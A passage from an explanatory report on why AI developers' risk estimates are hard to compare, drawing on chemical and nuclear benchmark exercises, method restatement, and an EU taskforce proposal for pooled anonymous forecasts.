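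The teams also disagreed about consequences. If a ship's tank ruptured in calm weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Their assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. For the plant's largest tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the entire contents escaped at once, while others took it to mean that an outer wall held the liquid and only vapour escaped. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty.

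The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were most likely. With common inputs, all six ranked failure of the ship unloading arm first, although their frequencies for it ranged from 1 in 125 to 1 in 77,000 a year. The plant also failed the Dutch criterion on every team's figures when they assumed an invented, densely populated neighbourhood. The criterion allowed only 10 people to be affected at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000.

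The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures each accident required, and got a very different ranking. By that measure, failure of the ship arm was among the least likely accidents, and rupture of a truck's tank, which the other teams had generally ranked last, was among the most likely. The count ignores how likely each failure is, so an accident that requires four likely failures can appear less likely than one that requires a single very unlikely failure.

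### The Ispra exercises

Before it helped to run ASSURANCE, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised four similar exercises for nuclear power. They covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and sequences of events (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*).

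The exercise on human error is especially relevant to AI because it also concerned behaviour that is hard to predict. Poucet (1988) reports in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part. They estimated how often staff at a German reactor would make mistakes during routine tests, and whether operators would respond correctly to a loss of outside power.

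Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, explain how the organisers narrowed the routine-test task in three phases:

1. Each team used its own methods. The teams divided the work into such different steps that nobody could compare the results.
2. The organisers specified two mistakes to analyse and two main methods to use. The estimates still varied widely.
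3. The organisers supplied every step of the analysis of one mistake except the final calculation. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained.

In the last phase, some teams used different tables from the same handbook method, and others used the same table but chose different rows. AI developers sharing a table for converting test scores into probabilities could easily choose different rows too, so the table would need rules for choosing one. Boring and colleagues report that even with the modelling differences removed, many estimates were several orders of magnitude apart. The two prescribed methods appeared to agree fairly well, partly because some teams had used one to calibrate the other.

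An earlier chemical exercise had a similar result. Eleven teams analysed an ammonia plant, and even those that identified hazards in the same way reached different answers. The organisers of the chemical exercises also found it very hard to compare results because the teams presented them so differently. Boring and colleagues see a need for a standard format.

None of these exercises compared the estimates with what happened, so they measured agreement rather than accuracy. Boring and colleagues also describe a smaller study, by Zimolong, that did. In a simulated factory, 48 people worked under twelve sets of conditions and made a particular error 2.9% of the time. One method had predicted 3.7% and another between 1.6% and 2.4%. But when judges ranked the twelve sets of conditions by difficulty, their ranking matched the real one only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. The judges were not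 experts, so specialists might have done better. The result still shows that people can get an overall rate roughly right while ranking individual cases badly.

### What the exercises imply for ranking developers

If two developers' own teams report risks that differ by a factor of three, the gap is very weak evidence about which model is more dangerous. Teams with decades of data on pipes differed by factors of 6 to 44 after they had agreed on the inputs. AI developers have much less data, so their teams will probably differ at least as much.

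The range a developer reports may not show how much estimates vary between teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Two developers could therefore publish ranges that do not overlap even if their models are equally dangerous.

The ASSURANCE teams agreed well on rankings, but each team ranked all the accidents itself. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring for comparing reports from developers that assess only their own models. A reader who took one ASSURANCE team's figure for the truck arm (1 in 480 a year) and another's for the ship arm (1 in 77,000 a year) would think the truck arm was about 160 times more likely to fail, even though both teams thought the ship arm was more likely to fail.

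The best remedy is for one independent team to assess every developer's model for at least a few scenarios, as the Federal Reserve does for banks. That team could still misjudge a model that works in an unusual way. An easier option is for every developer's team to assess the same test case, such as an old open-weight model. If A's team puts the test case at 1 in 1,000 and B's team puts it at 1 in 100,000, readers will know that A's team tends to give much higher figures. This exercise would also show how wide the ranges should be.

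### Separating a new model from a new method

A developer's reports on successive versions of its model have a similar problem when the method changes between them. In an invented case, version 3 had a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000 under the old method, and version 4 has a risk of 1 in 20,000 under a new one. The risk seems to have doubled. But when the developer reassesses version 3 with the new method, it gets 1 in 16,000. With $R$ for the risk,

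$$\frac{R_{4,\text{new}}}{R_{3,\text{old}}} = \frac{R_{4,\text{new}}}{R_{3,\text{new}}} \times \frac{R_{3,\text{new}}}{R_{3,\text{old}}} = 0.8 \times 2.5 = 2.$$

The new method multiplied the figure by 2.5, but the new model is 20% safer than the old one. Without the reassessment, readers would have concluded that the new model was less safe.

Countries already recalculate earlier years of their greenhouse-gas inventories when they adopt a better method, so that the whole series stays comparable. For example, they used to count a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide and now count it as 28. A country that emitted 10 million tonnes of methane a year before and after the change would appear to have raised its emissions from 250 to 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if it did not recalculate the earlier figure.

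AI developers would need to keep old models and test records to repeat an assessment. If version 2 no longer exists, the developer can scale its old figure by the change it found for version 3. If version 3's figure rose by a factor of 2.5, a risk of 1 in 100,000 for version 2 would become 1 in 40,000. This assumes the new method affects both versions equally. If the method now includes attacks by autonomous agents, and version 2 could not act as an agent, the scaled figure would be too high. The developer should therefore mark it as approximate.

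The world can also change between reports. If the number of criminal gangs doubles, the risk estimate for an unchanged model may rise. To isolate the effect of the new model, the developer has to assess both the old and new models for the same year, with the same attackers and defences.

A company could also use restatement to hide an embarrassing figure by switching to a method that gives a lower one. Old figures should stay public next to the restated ones, and someone other than the developer should decide when the common method changes. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in AI risk modelling depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update the models.

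### The EU's idea of pooled forecasts

In 2026, the Signatory Taskforce for the EU's Code of Practice considered a proposal to avoid mismatched reports by having every provider answer the same forecasting questions. The public would see one pooled, anonymous answer. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, signatories set up the taskforce to help them apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it.

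It is unclear whether the idea has gone any further. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, an account of the meeting on 17 July 2026, covers monitoring after release, copyright, and clauses that let companies respond to competitors' unsafe models, but does not mention forecasts.

If every company answered the same questions, their estimates would use the same event, period and baseline. Anonymous answers could also be more candid, since a company that publicly put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% might face lawsuits and alarmed customers. If the taskforce repeated the questions every six months, readers could see whether the companies as a group were becoming more worried.

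The pooled answer would not help anyone choose between developers, and it could hide disagreement, as pooled expert estimates do. If four companies answer 0.1% and a fifth answers 5%, neither the median of 0.1% nor the mean of about 1.1% shows that one company's estimate is 50 times as high as the others'. Publishing the lowest and highest answers would reveal the disagreement without naming any company.

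If all five companies estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by any AI model, they are forecasting the same event, and it makes sense to pool their answers. If each company estimates only the risk from its own model, the average doesn't describe any one company's model. The public would be exposed to all five risks, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5.4% if the risks are independent.

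Anonymity is also fragile in a small group. If a sixth company joined and the mean rose from 1.08% to 1.4% while the other answers stayed the same, anyone could calculate the newcomer's answer:

$$6 \times 1.4\% - 5 \times 1.08\% = 3\%.$$

The taskforce could reduce this risk by publishing only rounded medians, or by waiting until several companies had joined.

Outsiders could not check which companies forecast well, but the AI Office could keep the named answers and score them later. It could also compare each answer with the company's risk report. If a company forecast a 3% risk anonymously and reported 0.01% under its own name for the same event, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why. But companies that expected this comparison might give the lower figure both times, and the pooled forecast would lose much of the candour that anonymity was meant to provide.
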